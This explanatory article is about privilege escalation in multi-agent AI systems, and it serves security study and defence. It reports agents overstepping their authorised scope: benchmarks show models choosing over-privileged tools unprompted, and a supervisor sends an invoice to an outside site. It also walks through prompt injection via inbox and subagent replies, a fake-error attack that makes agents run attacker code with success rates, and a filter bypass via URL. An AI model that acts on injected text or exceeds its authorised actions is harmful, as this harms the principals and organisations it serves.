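# Privilege escalation through subagents in hierarchical AI agent systems

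## Supervisors, subagents and the privileges each holds

Privilege escalation through subagents is a security problem in systems where one AI agent, the supervisor, delegates work to others. The supervisor may not have permission to send a payment or delete a file, but it can still get this done if it can instruct a subagent that does. Computer security researchers and engineers have dealt with related problems for decades, and most of the terms come from that field. The newer element is the language model, which acts on ordinary text that may include a stranger's email. Six cyber security agencies from five countries published joint guidance on AI agents in May 2026. In announcing it, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), listed privilege escalation among the new risks.

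### Agents and harnesses

A large language model (LLM) on its own produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and plans again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by this loop.

The tools are ordinary software, such as database queries, file operations and web requests. To use one, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies the details. The harness, which is the software around the model, reads the request, runs the tool and feeds the result back to the model as more text. The harness also assembles the model's input in the first place, and it can pause before a risky call to ask a person for approval. (Reid and colleagues reserve the word "scaffold" for the part of this software that supplies tools and memory, but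 in everyday use "harness" covers both.)

A model can request any action it can describe, but the harness and the services behind it determine which actions are carried out. A privilege is an action that the harness and these services allow an agent to take.

### Handing work to a subagent

A subagent is an agent that works on part of a task for a supervisor, with its own context and its own privileges. The supervisor is also called an orchestrator, a main agent or a parent. A common reason to use subagents is to keep search results and log files from filling the supervisor's context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends sending side work involving such material to an isolated instance that returns only its result.

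Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes in detail how a supervisor hands a task to a subagent in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In outline, a user or administrator first writes a short file that gives the subagent a name, a description, instructions and, optionally, a list of tools. During a task, the supervisor compares the subagents' descriptions with the work needed, picks one and writes it a message describing the job. The harness starts the subagent with that message, the instructions from its file and usually the project's standing instructions, but without the conversation so far. When the subagent finishes, its report goes back to the supervisor as text. A user can insist on a particular subagent by name, but the supervisor still writes the task message, so the subagent receives the user's request in the supervisor's wording.

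A specialist is a subagent set up in advance for one kind of work. A supervisor may also spawn a subagent, which means launching a new one while the task is running. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) treats spawning as a distinct capability that an agent either has or lacks. In the paper's formal model, a new agent is created with a role, a set of capabilities, a rule for how much of its parent's memory it inherits, and a lifespan, which is either one bounded task or indefinite.

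The two kinds are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest, because Claude Code starts a fresh instance every time the supervisor calls a specialist. When assessing privileges, it is more useful to know whether a person set them beforehand or the supervisor, which has faults of its own, set them at launch. Subagents can also launch further subagents. By default, Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation. It normally stops new launches once 20 subagents are running, but does not limit the total over a session.

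Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives and concluded that, as of mid-2026, few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents, and that coding tools were the main exception. Customer-facing products sometimes route a query to a specialist agent, but usually as a single handover with one agent active at a time.

### Where a privilege sits

A subagent's privileges are most visible in its tool list. In Claude Code, a subagent's definition can allow or exclude named tools. If it does neither, the subagent inherits every tool available to subagents, so an omission widens access. The list can also understate what a subagent can do. Anthropic's documentation describes a research subagent that has search tools and a shell (a tool that runs typed commands) as unable to write files, but a shell can ordinarily write files unless another rule stops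 it. In another example from the same documentation, a database subagent has only a shell, and a script checks each command before it runs. The script refuses only commands that contain a database keyword for changing data, such as INSERT or DELETE, so an ordinary shell command that writes a file would still pass.

An agent's privileges depend on its credentials as much as on its tools. A credential is the password, key or token with which a tool logs in to another service. Two agents with the same database tool have different privileges if only one of them logs in with a read-only account. The sandbox, the restricted environment in which an agent's commands run, determines which files and programs those commands can touch. Network access is often a sandbox setting, but an inventory of privileges should list it separately because it determines whether data can leave the sandbox.

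The approval mode determines whether the harness stops to ask a person for permission. A subagent's privileges can depend on the supervisor's session as well as on its own definition. If the main session in Claude Code skips permission prompts, every subagent skips them too, regardless of the settings in its own definition file, but a subagent cannot turn that mode on by itself. Approvals can also spread from a subagent to its supervisor. When a user responds to a background subagent's prompt by granting a permission for the rest of the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the supervisor.

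An agent's privileges can vary independently of its context, which is the information it has from its instructions, the task message and the files it has read. Anthropic's documentation for its developer kit lists specialised knowledge and tool restrictions as separate reasons to create a subagent. For example, a database-migration specialist might need pages of advice on rolling back a failed change, while a document reviewer might need no special knowledge but should be unable to edit the documents.

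An instruction that forbids an agent from making payments is context. It may well influence the model, but the payment tool still works. Taking away the tool, or the login behind it, removes the privilege. A password that happens to appear in something the agent reads is only context until the agent also has a tool that can use it. It then becomes, in effect, a privilege that nobody listed.

### An invoice assistant

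An invented example will illustrate the remaining terms. A company runs an invoice assistant whose supervisor reads an inbox and can call on a mail reader, a payment specialist and a code runner. An employee in the accounts department asks the assistant to summarise the month's invoices, a read-only task. No agent pauses for human approval.

| Agent | Tools | Credential | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
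| Supervisor | Read messages in the inbox; call the three subagents | Read-only mail login | Mail server only |
| Mail reader | Open attachments and extract their text | Read-only mail login | Mail server only |
| Payment specialist | Look up payment records; send payments | Accounts login with payment rights | Accounts system only |
| Code runner | Run code and write files in a temporary workspace | None | Open internet |

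The principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts, here the company and the employee who speaks for it within the limits of her job. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly, for five layers from top to bottom: the human user, the deploying organisation, the orchestrator, its subagents and the tools. They still trace legitimate authority to the human at the top, so the difference is mostly in terminology.

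The authorised set contains the actions that the principal has allowed for the current task. For the summary, it covers reading the invoices, looking up whether the company has paid them, adding up the amounts in the temporary workspace and returning the result. It does not include sending a payment or uploading an invoice to an outside website.

This set depends on the task and can't be determined from a login. Surapani and colleagues separate authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether that request is allowed. The payment specialist's login is genuine, and the accounts system will accept it even when the request is for a summary, which doesn't involve making a payment.

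Security engineers try to keep privileges close to what each job needs, a principle called least privilege. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the joint guidance of the six agencies, calls for following it strictly and gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's. In another of its examples, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews that access only at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

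By that standard, the invoice assistant already has more privileges than it needs. Producing the summary requires reading payment records and doing arithmetic, but not making payments or connecting to the open internet. The extra privileges create a security risk, although nothing improper has happened so far.

### When reaching further is escalation

Privilege escalation means using privileges that exist somewhere in the system to bring about an action outside the authorised set. It is easily confused with whether the supervisor achieved something it could not do with its own tools, which is the wrong test.

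Systems very often use specialist subagents because they can hold privileges the supervisor lacks. Anthropic describes giving a subagent a connection to an outside server that the main conversation doesn't have: "The subagent gets the tools; the parent conversation doesn't." The invoice supervisor cannot open the accounts system, but it can ask the payment specialist whether an invoice is still outstanding, as the principal intended. If the supervisor instead tells the specialist to pay the invoice, the instruction takes the same route and uses the same credential, but the payment is an escalation because it is outside the set of actions the principal authorised.

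The mistaken test also fails in the other direction. The supervisor's own mail login may let it read messages unrelated to invoices, and reading them would go beyond the task even with no subagent involved.

A security review that checks only the supervisor's tool list would therefore miss most of what matters, since nothing on the list looks more dangerous than reading mail and calling three subagents. Prohibiting every call to a more privileged agent would make the specialists useless. A review should instead compare the authorised set with the supervisor's reachable privileges, meaning everything it can bring about directly or through agents it can instruct or launch.

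### Three origins of an unauthorised request

An instruction to pay that reaches the payment specialist may have started with a user who lacks the right to order payments, such as a warehouse worker who has access to the assistant and is allowed to view invoices but not pay them. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar case in which an insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions cover deletion and nothing checks whether the insider belongs to the privileged IT group. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, a program that uses its own privileges for a requester who is not entitled to the result.

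The instruction may instead have come from the inbox. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if its principal had written them. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is an especially awkward source because the agent has permission to read it and outsiders can send text to it. They treat injection as a way round authorisation, since the agent acts on the attacker's text with the authority of the user whose task it is carrying out. Unlike the warehouse worker, the accounts employee may have every right to order payments, so a check on her entitlement would pass even though she never asked for this one.

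A supervisor working on a legitimate request may also choose a route that its principal has not allowed, without anyone asking it to. Suppose an attached invoice will not open, and the supervisor has the code runner send the file to a free conversion website. The company's invoice is now on someone else's server, and a filter that looks for hostile text would not catch this because there is no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent with the goal of maximising uptime that turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

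*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which several tools can each complete a task, but some carry more privilege than necessary. It measures whether an agent picks a higher-privilege tool immediately and whether it switches to one after a temporary failure. The results suggest that a wide range of mainstream models commonly choose more privilege than they need. The tests were simulated, with few tools and at most five turns, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens in working deployments.

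*FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark of over-privilege in agent skills, also tests models under ordinary conditions without an attacker, and its results suggest how models come to choose tools with more privilege than they need. Models treated a request about several items as a reason to use a tool with access to all resources, when they could have used a narrower tool repeatedly. They also treated a missing optional feature in the permitted tool as a reason to use a more powerful tool that had it.

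Both benchmarks concern an agent choosing among tools or skills. A supervisor choosing among subagents faces much the same choice, so the habit probably carries over, but that is an inference from these results. Not every over-privileged choice is an escalation. If the supervisor has the code runner add up a column of figures when a calculator would do, it uses more privilege than it needs but stays within the authorised set.

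The three origins can be hard to tell apart afterwards, because the accounts system records a payment under the specialist's valid login whether it started with a warehouse worker, a hostile email or the supervisor's own plan. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that in the procurement case, actions under a trusted agent's identity leave audit logs that look legitimate, which delays detection.

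## Calculating what a supervisor can reach through its subagents

Calculating in advance what a supervisor could do through its subagents is useful because an escalation may look like ordinary work in the audit logs. The calculation requires an inventory of every agent's privileges, a record of which agents can instruct which others, and a list of the agents the supervisor may spawn. It does not require predicting how a model will behave.

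### The reach formula

For an agent a, Reach(a) is the smallest set of actions that contains:

- a's own privileges
- whatever each agent that a can instruct will do at a's request
- the reach of every configuration that a can spawn.

A configuration here means the tools, credentials and sandbox settings with which the harness launches a subagent. In symbols:

Reach(a) = Own(a) ∪ ⋃ Serves(b, a) ∪ ⋃ Reach(c)

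The symbol ∪ means the union of sets. Here *b* stands for each agent that *a* can instruct, and *c* for each configuration that *a* can spawn. Serves(*b*, *a*) is the part of *b*'s reach that *b* will use when *a* instructs it.

Serves(b, a) is smaller than Reach(b) only if something reliably refuses some of a's requests. A policy check, ordinary software outside the model that permits or refuses actions, can do this. An instruction telling the specialist to turn down odd requests does not count, because it is only text in the model's context. For a spawned subagent, the formula includes the subagent's whole reach, because the supervisor picks the configuration and writes the task.

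The definition asks for the smallest such set because agents may be able to instruct each other in a loop. In practice the calculation goes as follows:

1. Start with the supervisor's own privileges.
2. Add what each agent it can instruct will do for it, and the privileges of each configuration it can spawn.
3. Repeat for the agents and configurations that those can instruct or spawn.
4. Stop when a round adds nothing new.

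The process must end because the inventory is finite. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) applies the same repeat-until-stable method to AI capabilities in general and gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the inventory. Compiling an accurate inventory is therefore harder than running the calculation.

The escalation gap is Reach(a) minus the authorised set. The authorised set changes with the task, so the same supervisor can have a different gap for each one.

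A supervisor's reach depends heavily on how the agents communicate. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which agents message each other individually from those in which they broadcast. If every agent receives and acts on every message, each can instruct all the others, so without policy checks they all have the same reach.

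### The invoice assistant with three fixed subagents

Suppose no policy check filters the supervisor's requests in the invoice assistant. The task is still the read-only summary of the month's invoices. The supervisor's subagents cannot call one another, so the calculation is complete after one round.

| Action | Reached through | In the authorised set? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the month's invoice emails | Supervisor's own login | Yes |
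| Read any other message in the inbox | Supervisor's own login | No |
| Open the attached invoices | Mail reader | Yes |
| Open any other attachment | Mail reader | No |
| Check whether the company has paid these invoices | Payment specialist | Yes |
| Look up any other payment record | Payment specialist | No |
| Send payments | Payment specialist | No |
| Add up the amounts in the temporary workspace | Code runner | Yes |
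| Run any other code there | Code runner | No |
| Exchange data with any internet address | Code runner | No |

The gap has six entries, five of which come through subagents. The number of entries is a poor measure of danger, since a wrong payment costs money immediately and a stray script in a temporary workspace may do no harm. The list is more useful for deciding what to remove. Giving the payment specialist a read-only accounts login and cutting off the code runner's internet access would remove the two worst entries, and the assistant could still produce the summary.

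The entries also need enough detail to distinguish individual actions. If the employee's next request is to pay one invoice, the authorised set gains a single payment, of a stated amount to a stated supplier. A login that can send any payment leaves every other payment in the gap.

### Adding permission to spawn

Giving the supervisor a tool for spawning subagents doesn't change its reach if the harness will launch only copies of the three existing subagents, however many copies it runs. Its reach also stays the same if the harness limits each new subagent to privileges the supervisor itself holds. This limit follows the rule of attenuation, under which a grant passed on may be narrower than its source but never wider.

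The formal model by Cai and colleagues has a looser rule. A new subagent's inherited memory cannot exceed its parent's, but its access to tools and services depends on its assigned role, with no stated limit based on the parent's access. Under such a rule, a supervisor that can spawn subagents can reach, through them, anything available to the most powerful role the harness will assign.

Suppose the company's harness works this way and also stores logins for two other assistants. One login can send email from the accounts department's address, and the other can edit the supplier register, including bank details. The supervisor may choose any tools and any stored login for a new subagent. The gap now contains:

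- the six earlier entries
- sending email in the accounts department's name
- changing the supplier register.

A spawned subagent might be able to spawn others, but they would use the same stored logins, so another round adds nothing. The original subagents are unchanged, and the supervisor's tool list is only one line longer.

Some entries are more dangerous in combination than separately. If the accounts system pays only registered suppliers, the payment specialist cannot send money to a stranger. But a supervisor that can also have the register edited can get the stranger added and then paid.

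### Agents that are safe only apart

The formula so far pools privileges without counting what they make possible in combination. For example, one agent might be able to read confidential files but not contact anyone outside the company, while another can send messages outside but not open files. A reviewer who checked separately whether each agent could leak a confidential file would approve both. But a leak becomes possible if the first agent can pass text to the second, directly or through a supervisor.

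The invoice assistant has this problem even without permission to spawn subagents. The agents that can read mail have no internet access, and the code runner has no mail login. But the supervisor can copy an invoice into its message to the code runner, so the gap also includes uploading invoices, the rest of the inbox and the payment records to an outside website.

Security researchers know the pattern from Android phones, where they call it collusion. In Ji and colleagues' example, one app reads Gmail credentials and passes them to another that has internet access.

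The calculation must therefore also add any further action when the set contains everything needed for it and the agents involved can pass the necessary material along. Spera formalises this with rules that have several preconditions. A set of capabilities is safe if applying all the rules to it never produces anything forbidden. The proof uses two harmless capabilities, one forbidden capability, and one rule by which the harmless two together produce the forbidden one, so combining capabilities that are safe separately can create an unsafe set.

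Spera also shows that the failure cannot appear in a diagram where each arrow leads from one capability to just one other, because pooling two sets of capabilities there never reaches anything that neither set could reach alone. A chart showing only which agent calls which will therefore not show this failure.

Spera works for a vendor, Minerva CQ, and has a provisional patent on the method, but the theorem is easy to check by hand. Spera concedes that security researchers have studied escalation through combined capabilities for decades. Spera seems mistaken in claiming that it is computationally hard to recognise a minimal unsafe set (one that becomes safe if it loses any member), because the paper's own fast algorithm can test the whole set and then test it again with each member left out. Listing all such sets could still take very long, since there may be a huge number of them.

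Spera also reports that 42.6 per cent of 900 recorded multi-tool runs contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once. This suggests that combinations are common in ordinary tool use, but it does not show how many are dangerous.

A companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), applies the idea to customer service at a telecoms company. A billing agent and a payment agent are each safe alone, but their combined capabilities reach a forbidden one. The paper describes every pair of agents in this example as safe, which cannot be right because these two agents are an unsafe pair. Pooling the capabilities of each pair would have caught the problem, but this test fails when a forbidden action needs contributions from three agents, so it is better to pool the capabilities of the whole system.

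*Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the corresponding argument for skills, the packaged abilities that users add to an agent. If a combination of skills is safe, each skill in it is safe, but skills that are safe individually can be unsafe together, so vetting them one at a time cannot reveal what they make possible only in combination.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) construct a case in which harm depends on a single message. One kind of agent only sends a number. The other kind does nothing unless it receives its own trigger number, which makes it run a dangerous program. Each agent is harmless alone, and a pair is dangerous only if the number sent matches the trigger.

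This means no list of approved agents can show which pairs are safe. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so the list would have to include all four, even though sender 1 is unsafe with receiver 1.

The example is a stronger objection to testing agents than to calculating their reach. The receiver could run the dangerous program all along, so an inventory of its privileges would include it even if no test triggered it.

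### What the older theory can decide

In the 1970s, computer scientists studied whether it is always possible to calculate how far a right can spread. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represented a computer system as an access matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the rights the subject has over the object.

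Commands change the matrix through six basic operations: adding or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object. Each command carries out one or more of these operations and may first test whether certain rights are present. For example, one command lets a file's owner give another program the right to read it.

The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could give a subject a right it did not already have. Harrison and colleagues proved that this is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, this holds even for monotonic systems, which never remove anything.

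The result still allows someone to settle the question for a particular system, or even for a whole class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave a method for systems in which each command performs a single basic operation, though they called these "not terribly realistic". Creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations, and so does spawning a subagent and giving it a tool, so spawning falls outside that class. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about single-operation systems, but neither overturns the general result.

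One of the 1976 examples closely resembles a supervisor and its subagent. A program may read a file "indirectly" if it has a special right over another program that can read the file. The command adds the read right to the matrix and immediately deletes it, so the matrix looks the same before and after. Harrison and colleagues still count the program as having briefly held the right. An inventory of standing permissions would not show this temporary right, just as the supervisor's tool list does not include payments.

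In *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976) warned that simple protection rules can interact in very complex ways and that informal arguments often overlook this. Their work led to the take-grant model, which has a few fixed rules instead of whatever commands a designer writes. The model is a diagram of subjects and objects joined by arrows, and each arrow is labeled with rights. If Ann has the "take" right over Bob, she can acquire any right that Bob holds. If she has the "grant" right over Bob, she can give him any right of her own. Subjects can also create new objects and give up rights.

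With those rules, an algorithm can decide whether a right can leak. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* contrasts this case, where the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the system, with the general case, which is undecidable. The answer stays quick to compute even if subjects can create new objects without limit. It can therefore still be possible to calculate a supervisor's reach when spawning is unlimited, provided that the rules for spawning are simple and fixed.

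Some of these models' assumptions suit AI agents well. Both models assume the worst case, that any permitted command may run at any time and in any order, which is sensible for a language model that might request anything. Being able to instruct a subagent is also much like having the "take" right over it, although the supervisor gets only the result of the subagent's action and never holds its login.

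The models also assume that the system enforces its rules and that nobody can rewrite them. That assumption holds where the harness controls tools and credentials, but not where an agent can edit the files that define roles and permissions. Such an agent can change the inventory during the task, so anyone calculating its reach must count write access to those files as access to everything the agent could gain by editing them.

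Neither model includes the task. The rights in a cell of the matrix do not depend on what the employee has asked for, so these models can help calculate reach but cannot be used to determine the authorised set.

Harrison and colleagues also deliberately left general-purpose computation out of their model, but many agents can write and run code. Franco and Gershenson illustrate the problem with an agent that runs one program and, if that program ever finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent is safe means predicting whether the first program will finish, which no algorithm can do for all programs. A list of approved tools does not solve the problem if it includes a code interpreter, because the dangerous program can reach the interpreter as data.

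Real agents have limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. Franco and Gershenson prove that it is still PSPACE-complete, so no method is likely to be practical in the worst case.

The reach calculation avoids this difficulty by giving up precision. It treats "run code" as everything the sandbox permits instead of guessing which programs the agent will write. The result will include many actions that no agent would take, and it can be no more accurate than the description of the sandbox.

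### Two definitions of escalation

Even with a complete list of reachable actions, an analyst must still decide which ones to subtract. Two recent papers offer different tests for when an agent has overstepped.

Ji and colleagues define escalation as any action outside T_q, the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil a user's query q. Actions include tool calls and messages between agents, with all their details, so asking the payment specialist for an unneeded payment would count as escalation even if the specialist refused. They build a defence called SEAgent around this definition.

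*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines confused deputy attacks using a permission graph, which records which people, agents and systems may access which others. An attack occurs when an agent uses a resource for an authenticated user who has no permission for it, but the agent does.

In their own example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an assistant that has access to show everyone's salaries. Under Siu and colleagues' condition, answering is a confused deputy attack. But under Ji and colleagues' definition, read literally, it is not escalation, because the request requires querying the database.

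The disagreement is reversed when a hostile email makes the supervisor order a payment during the summary task. Ji and colleagues would call the payment an escalation because it is outside T_q, but it does not meet the confused-deputy condition if the accounts employee is allowed to order payments. Siu and colleagues would still catch it as an indirect prompt injection, since the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and did not serve the task.

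The formal definition of T_q refers only to the query, though Ji and colleagues may intend T_q to depend on who is asking as well. They list queries from malicious users among their five routes of attack, and in their smart-home example a guest tries to get the front door opened.

Their definition can also be too strict. A supervisor that looks up the same invoice twice has done more than the minimum, but few principals would object. The authorised set should therefore include some harmless extra work but exclude anything the user is not entitled to request. If the company is a principal as well as the employee, the salary query falls outside the set, no matter how clearly the employee asks for it.

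Both papers rely on what they call oracles, which are ideal sources of information that no real system has. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance. Siu and colleagues need to know which text caused an action and whether the action served the user's aim, and they say real defences can only approximate this. A company can calculate reach from its own configuration files, but to determine the authorised set, it needs people to write down what each kind of task allows.

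Ji and colleagues also assume that agents escalate only when hostile input prompts them to. This excludes a supervisor that picks an unauthorised route by itself. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* and *FORTIS* make the assumption doubtful, because both report a tendency towards unnecessary privilege. The escalation gap does not depend on this assumption, because an action belongs in the gap regardless of what would trigger it.

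## Requests to an existing subagent that holds more privileges

Suppose the warehouse worker, who may only view invoices, asks the invoice assistant to pay one. The company's login page confirms that he has an account. The supervisor turns his request into a task message for the payment specialist, which need not mention him. The harness confirms that the supervisor may call the payment specialist. The specialist uses its payment tool, and the accounts system confirms that the tool's login has payment rights. All three checks work correctly, but the company still pays an invoice at the request of someone who had no right to order the payment.

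The payment specialist can do little about this because it receives the supervisor's message without the conversation behind it. An order from the accounts department and one from the warehouse can therefore reach it in identical words. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes this as typical of such hierarchies, in which subagents carry out a supervisor's instructions without verifying them independently.

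### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) calls his account of it "a nearly true story" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operating system let it write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed that name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

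Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own special permission. It could not specify which one to use for a particular file. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. Rejecting the billing file by name would not have been enough, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there.

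Tymshare first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for that file.

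The payment specialist also has authority from two sources, since it acts for whoever made the request but pays with its own login. With effort, Tymshare's engineers could have examined every place where the compiler's code wrote a file. But a language model decides when to pay by interpreting text, so there is no comparable list of places to examine.

### Permission re-delegation between phone apps

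Android phones are a closer precedent, because each app has its own permissions and apps can send requests to one another. *Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt, Wang and colleagues, 2011) studied cases where an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it. The study surveyed 872 apps: the 16 system apps supplied with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. An app was at risk if it held a sensitive permission and accepted background requests from any other app. This was true of 320 apps, or 37 per cent.

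An attack would not necessarily work on an app that was at risk. The researchers looked for working attacks only in the system apps, 11 of which were at risk. They found 15 vulnerabilities in five of them, and their search tool probably missed others. The Settings app, for example, would switch wifi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off for any app that sent it the same message as its own buttons. Developers had seldom added their own checks. In a random sample of 50 apps that accepted outside requests, only one checked its caller's permissions to protect a background component.

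Felt and colleagues' defence, IPC Inspection, put the check in the operating system. (IPC stands for inter-process communication, the messages that running programs send each other.) When a requester R sends a message to a deputy D, the deputy's permissions P(D) shrink to those that both apps hold:

New P(D) = P(D) ∩ P(R)

The symbol ∩ means the intersection of two sets. The requester's permissions stay the same. The rule also covers chains, so an app gains nothing by sending its request through a third app. Android would normally open a separate copy of the deputy for each such request, so that the user's copy kept its full permissions. In tests, the defense stopped every attack the researchers had found.

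The rule also interfered with legitimate requests, because some apps would have had to ask for more permissions. An app called Beer Cloud, which found bars serving a particular beer, relied on a separate barcode scanner to identify the bottle. Beer Cloud would have needed camera permission itself, although it never used the camera directly. ScrobbleDroid, which posted the user's recently played songs to a website, would have needed four more permissions to communicate with the music player, although the player's background service did not use all four. Felt and colleagues examined 20 randomly chosen apps and found that 11 deliberately made or served such requests, so their developers might have had to change them. The researchers suggested that the phone could instead ask the user to approve a temporary permission.

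If the rule were applied literally to the invoice assistant, the payment specialist would be useless. The supervisor has no accounts login, so the specialist would lose its own accounts access whenever the supervisor called it, and could not check whether an invoice was outstanding. Giving the supervisor an accounts login would let the specialist work again but remove the reason for having a separate specialist.

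Intersecting the specialist's privileges with those of the person making the request would work better. The warehouse worker's payment would then fail, while the accounts employee could still have the specialist look up payments. But a payment prompted by a hostile email during her task would still go through, as it would with any check on entitlement alone.

Felt and colleagues also chose not to reduce an app's permissions when it receives a reply. If they had, Beer Cloud would have lost access to the user's location as soon as the barcode scanner answered, because the scanner had no location permission. They accepted that a malicious reply could mislead a privileged app, but considered this uncommon. Misleading replies are a much larger problem for AI agents, because a supervisor reads each subagent's reply to decide what to do next.

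A check on messages can also miss requests sent another way. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* notes that apps can communicate through files or local network connections, bypassing the part of Android that checks messages between apps. Agents that share a workspace can similarly bypass a message check if one leaves instructions in a file that another reads.

### When a subagent's reply redirects the supervisor

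*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, March 2025) demonstrated an attack that works through a subagent's replies. In the systems tested, one agent could read files or web pages and another could run code. The user asked only to see the contents of a file or page, which an attacker had written. The reading agent returned the attacker's text, which looked like an error report, and the supervisor responded to the supposed error by having the other agent run the attacker's program. No component checked whether the user's request to read the file or page also authorized running code from it. The attacker never had access to the system, and the reading agent needed no permission to run code.

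The researchers used AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building such systems. They tested AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent. Magentic-One has a supervisor that keeps a record of the task, Selector has a supervisor without that record, and Round-Robin gives every agent a turn in a fixed order. For each combination of framework and model, they tried three versions of the false error and two wordings of the user's request, and ran each pairing ten times.

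The table gives the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded when the user asked about a malicious web page that led the system to download a harmful file. The means are recalculated from the individual results.

| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58 | 88 | 88 | 33 | 67 |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65 | 98 | 78 | 38 | 70 |
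| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73 | 100 | 73 | 60 | 77 |
| CrewAI | 62 | 43 | not tested | not tested | 53 |
| MetaGPT | 90 | 88 | 14 | 2 | 49 |

Triedman and colleagues report averages of 45 to 64 per cent for this attack, but these don't match their own results for individual models. They seem to have swapped the AutoGen averages with those for a malicious local file.

The attack's success also depended on how it was delivered. When a single web page held both the false error and the harmful program, AutoGen's average success rates fell to between 19 and 22 per cent. MetaGPT almost never ran a malicious local file. The Round-Robin results show that the attack doesn't need a supervisor to choose which agent to call, since Round-Robin agents take turns and can see part of one another's history.

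When asked directly to run harmful code, GPT-4o refused 72 per cent of the time and never complied; the remaining runs ended in errors or some other action. Yet systems built on GPT-4o ran the attacker's code in 58 to 90 per cent of the runs in the table. The comparison is not exact, because the direct request made the harmful purpose plain, whereas the hijacked supervisor was trying to open a file. The contrast is also weaker for the two Gemini models, which never refused the direct request and carried it out about 40 per cent of the time.

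Three published prompt injections almost never worked in these systems, so Triedman and colleagues present theirs as a new kind of attack. Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* treats it as a variant of prompt injection that targets the choice of which agent acts next. The second description seems better, because the attack still works by getting an agent to follow the attacker's text.

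In July 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reproduced the attack with Google's Agent Development Kit. In this version, the web-reading agent could pass work directly to the code-running agent, so the attacker did not have to mislead the supervisor first. The invoice assistant does not have this direct route because its subagents cannot call one another.

In another Trail of Bits demonstration, the web-reading agent had a tool that used a model to screen web content for attacks. The attack succeeded because it arrived in the web address the user supplied, which the tool did not screen. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so these demonstrations show that the attacks are possible but not how often they work.

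### Tests on newer models

Triedman and colleagues tested four models that are now old, so their results are weak evidence of how often the full attack would work today. The closest test on 2026 products covers only whether a supervisor believes a subagent's false report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records in a collection of files and put 180 questions, all answerable from the genuine files, to Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They compared supervisors that searched the files themselves with supervisors that sent a weaker subagent to search them.

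In Claude Code, the supervisor ran on Claude Opus 5 and its subagents on the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. With one set of forgeries, the supervisor gave the forged answer once when it read the files itself and 75 times when it relied on the subagent. In Codex, a different forgery produced no errors when the supervisor read the files and 44 when a weaker subagent read them. When the subagent used the same model as the supervisor, errors fell to zero in Claude Code and one in Codex.

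Wang and Mannby's conclusion that the weakest agent determines a system's safety is too broad. Their clearest results involve forgeries that the supervisor could recognise. With another forgery, the Codex supervisor working alone got 172 of 180 questions wrong, so having a stronger agent read it would not necessarily have helped.

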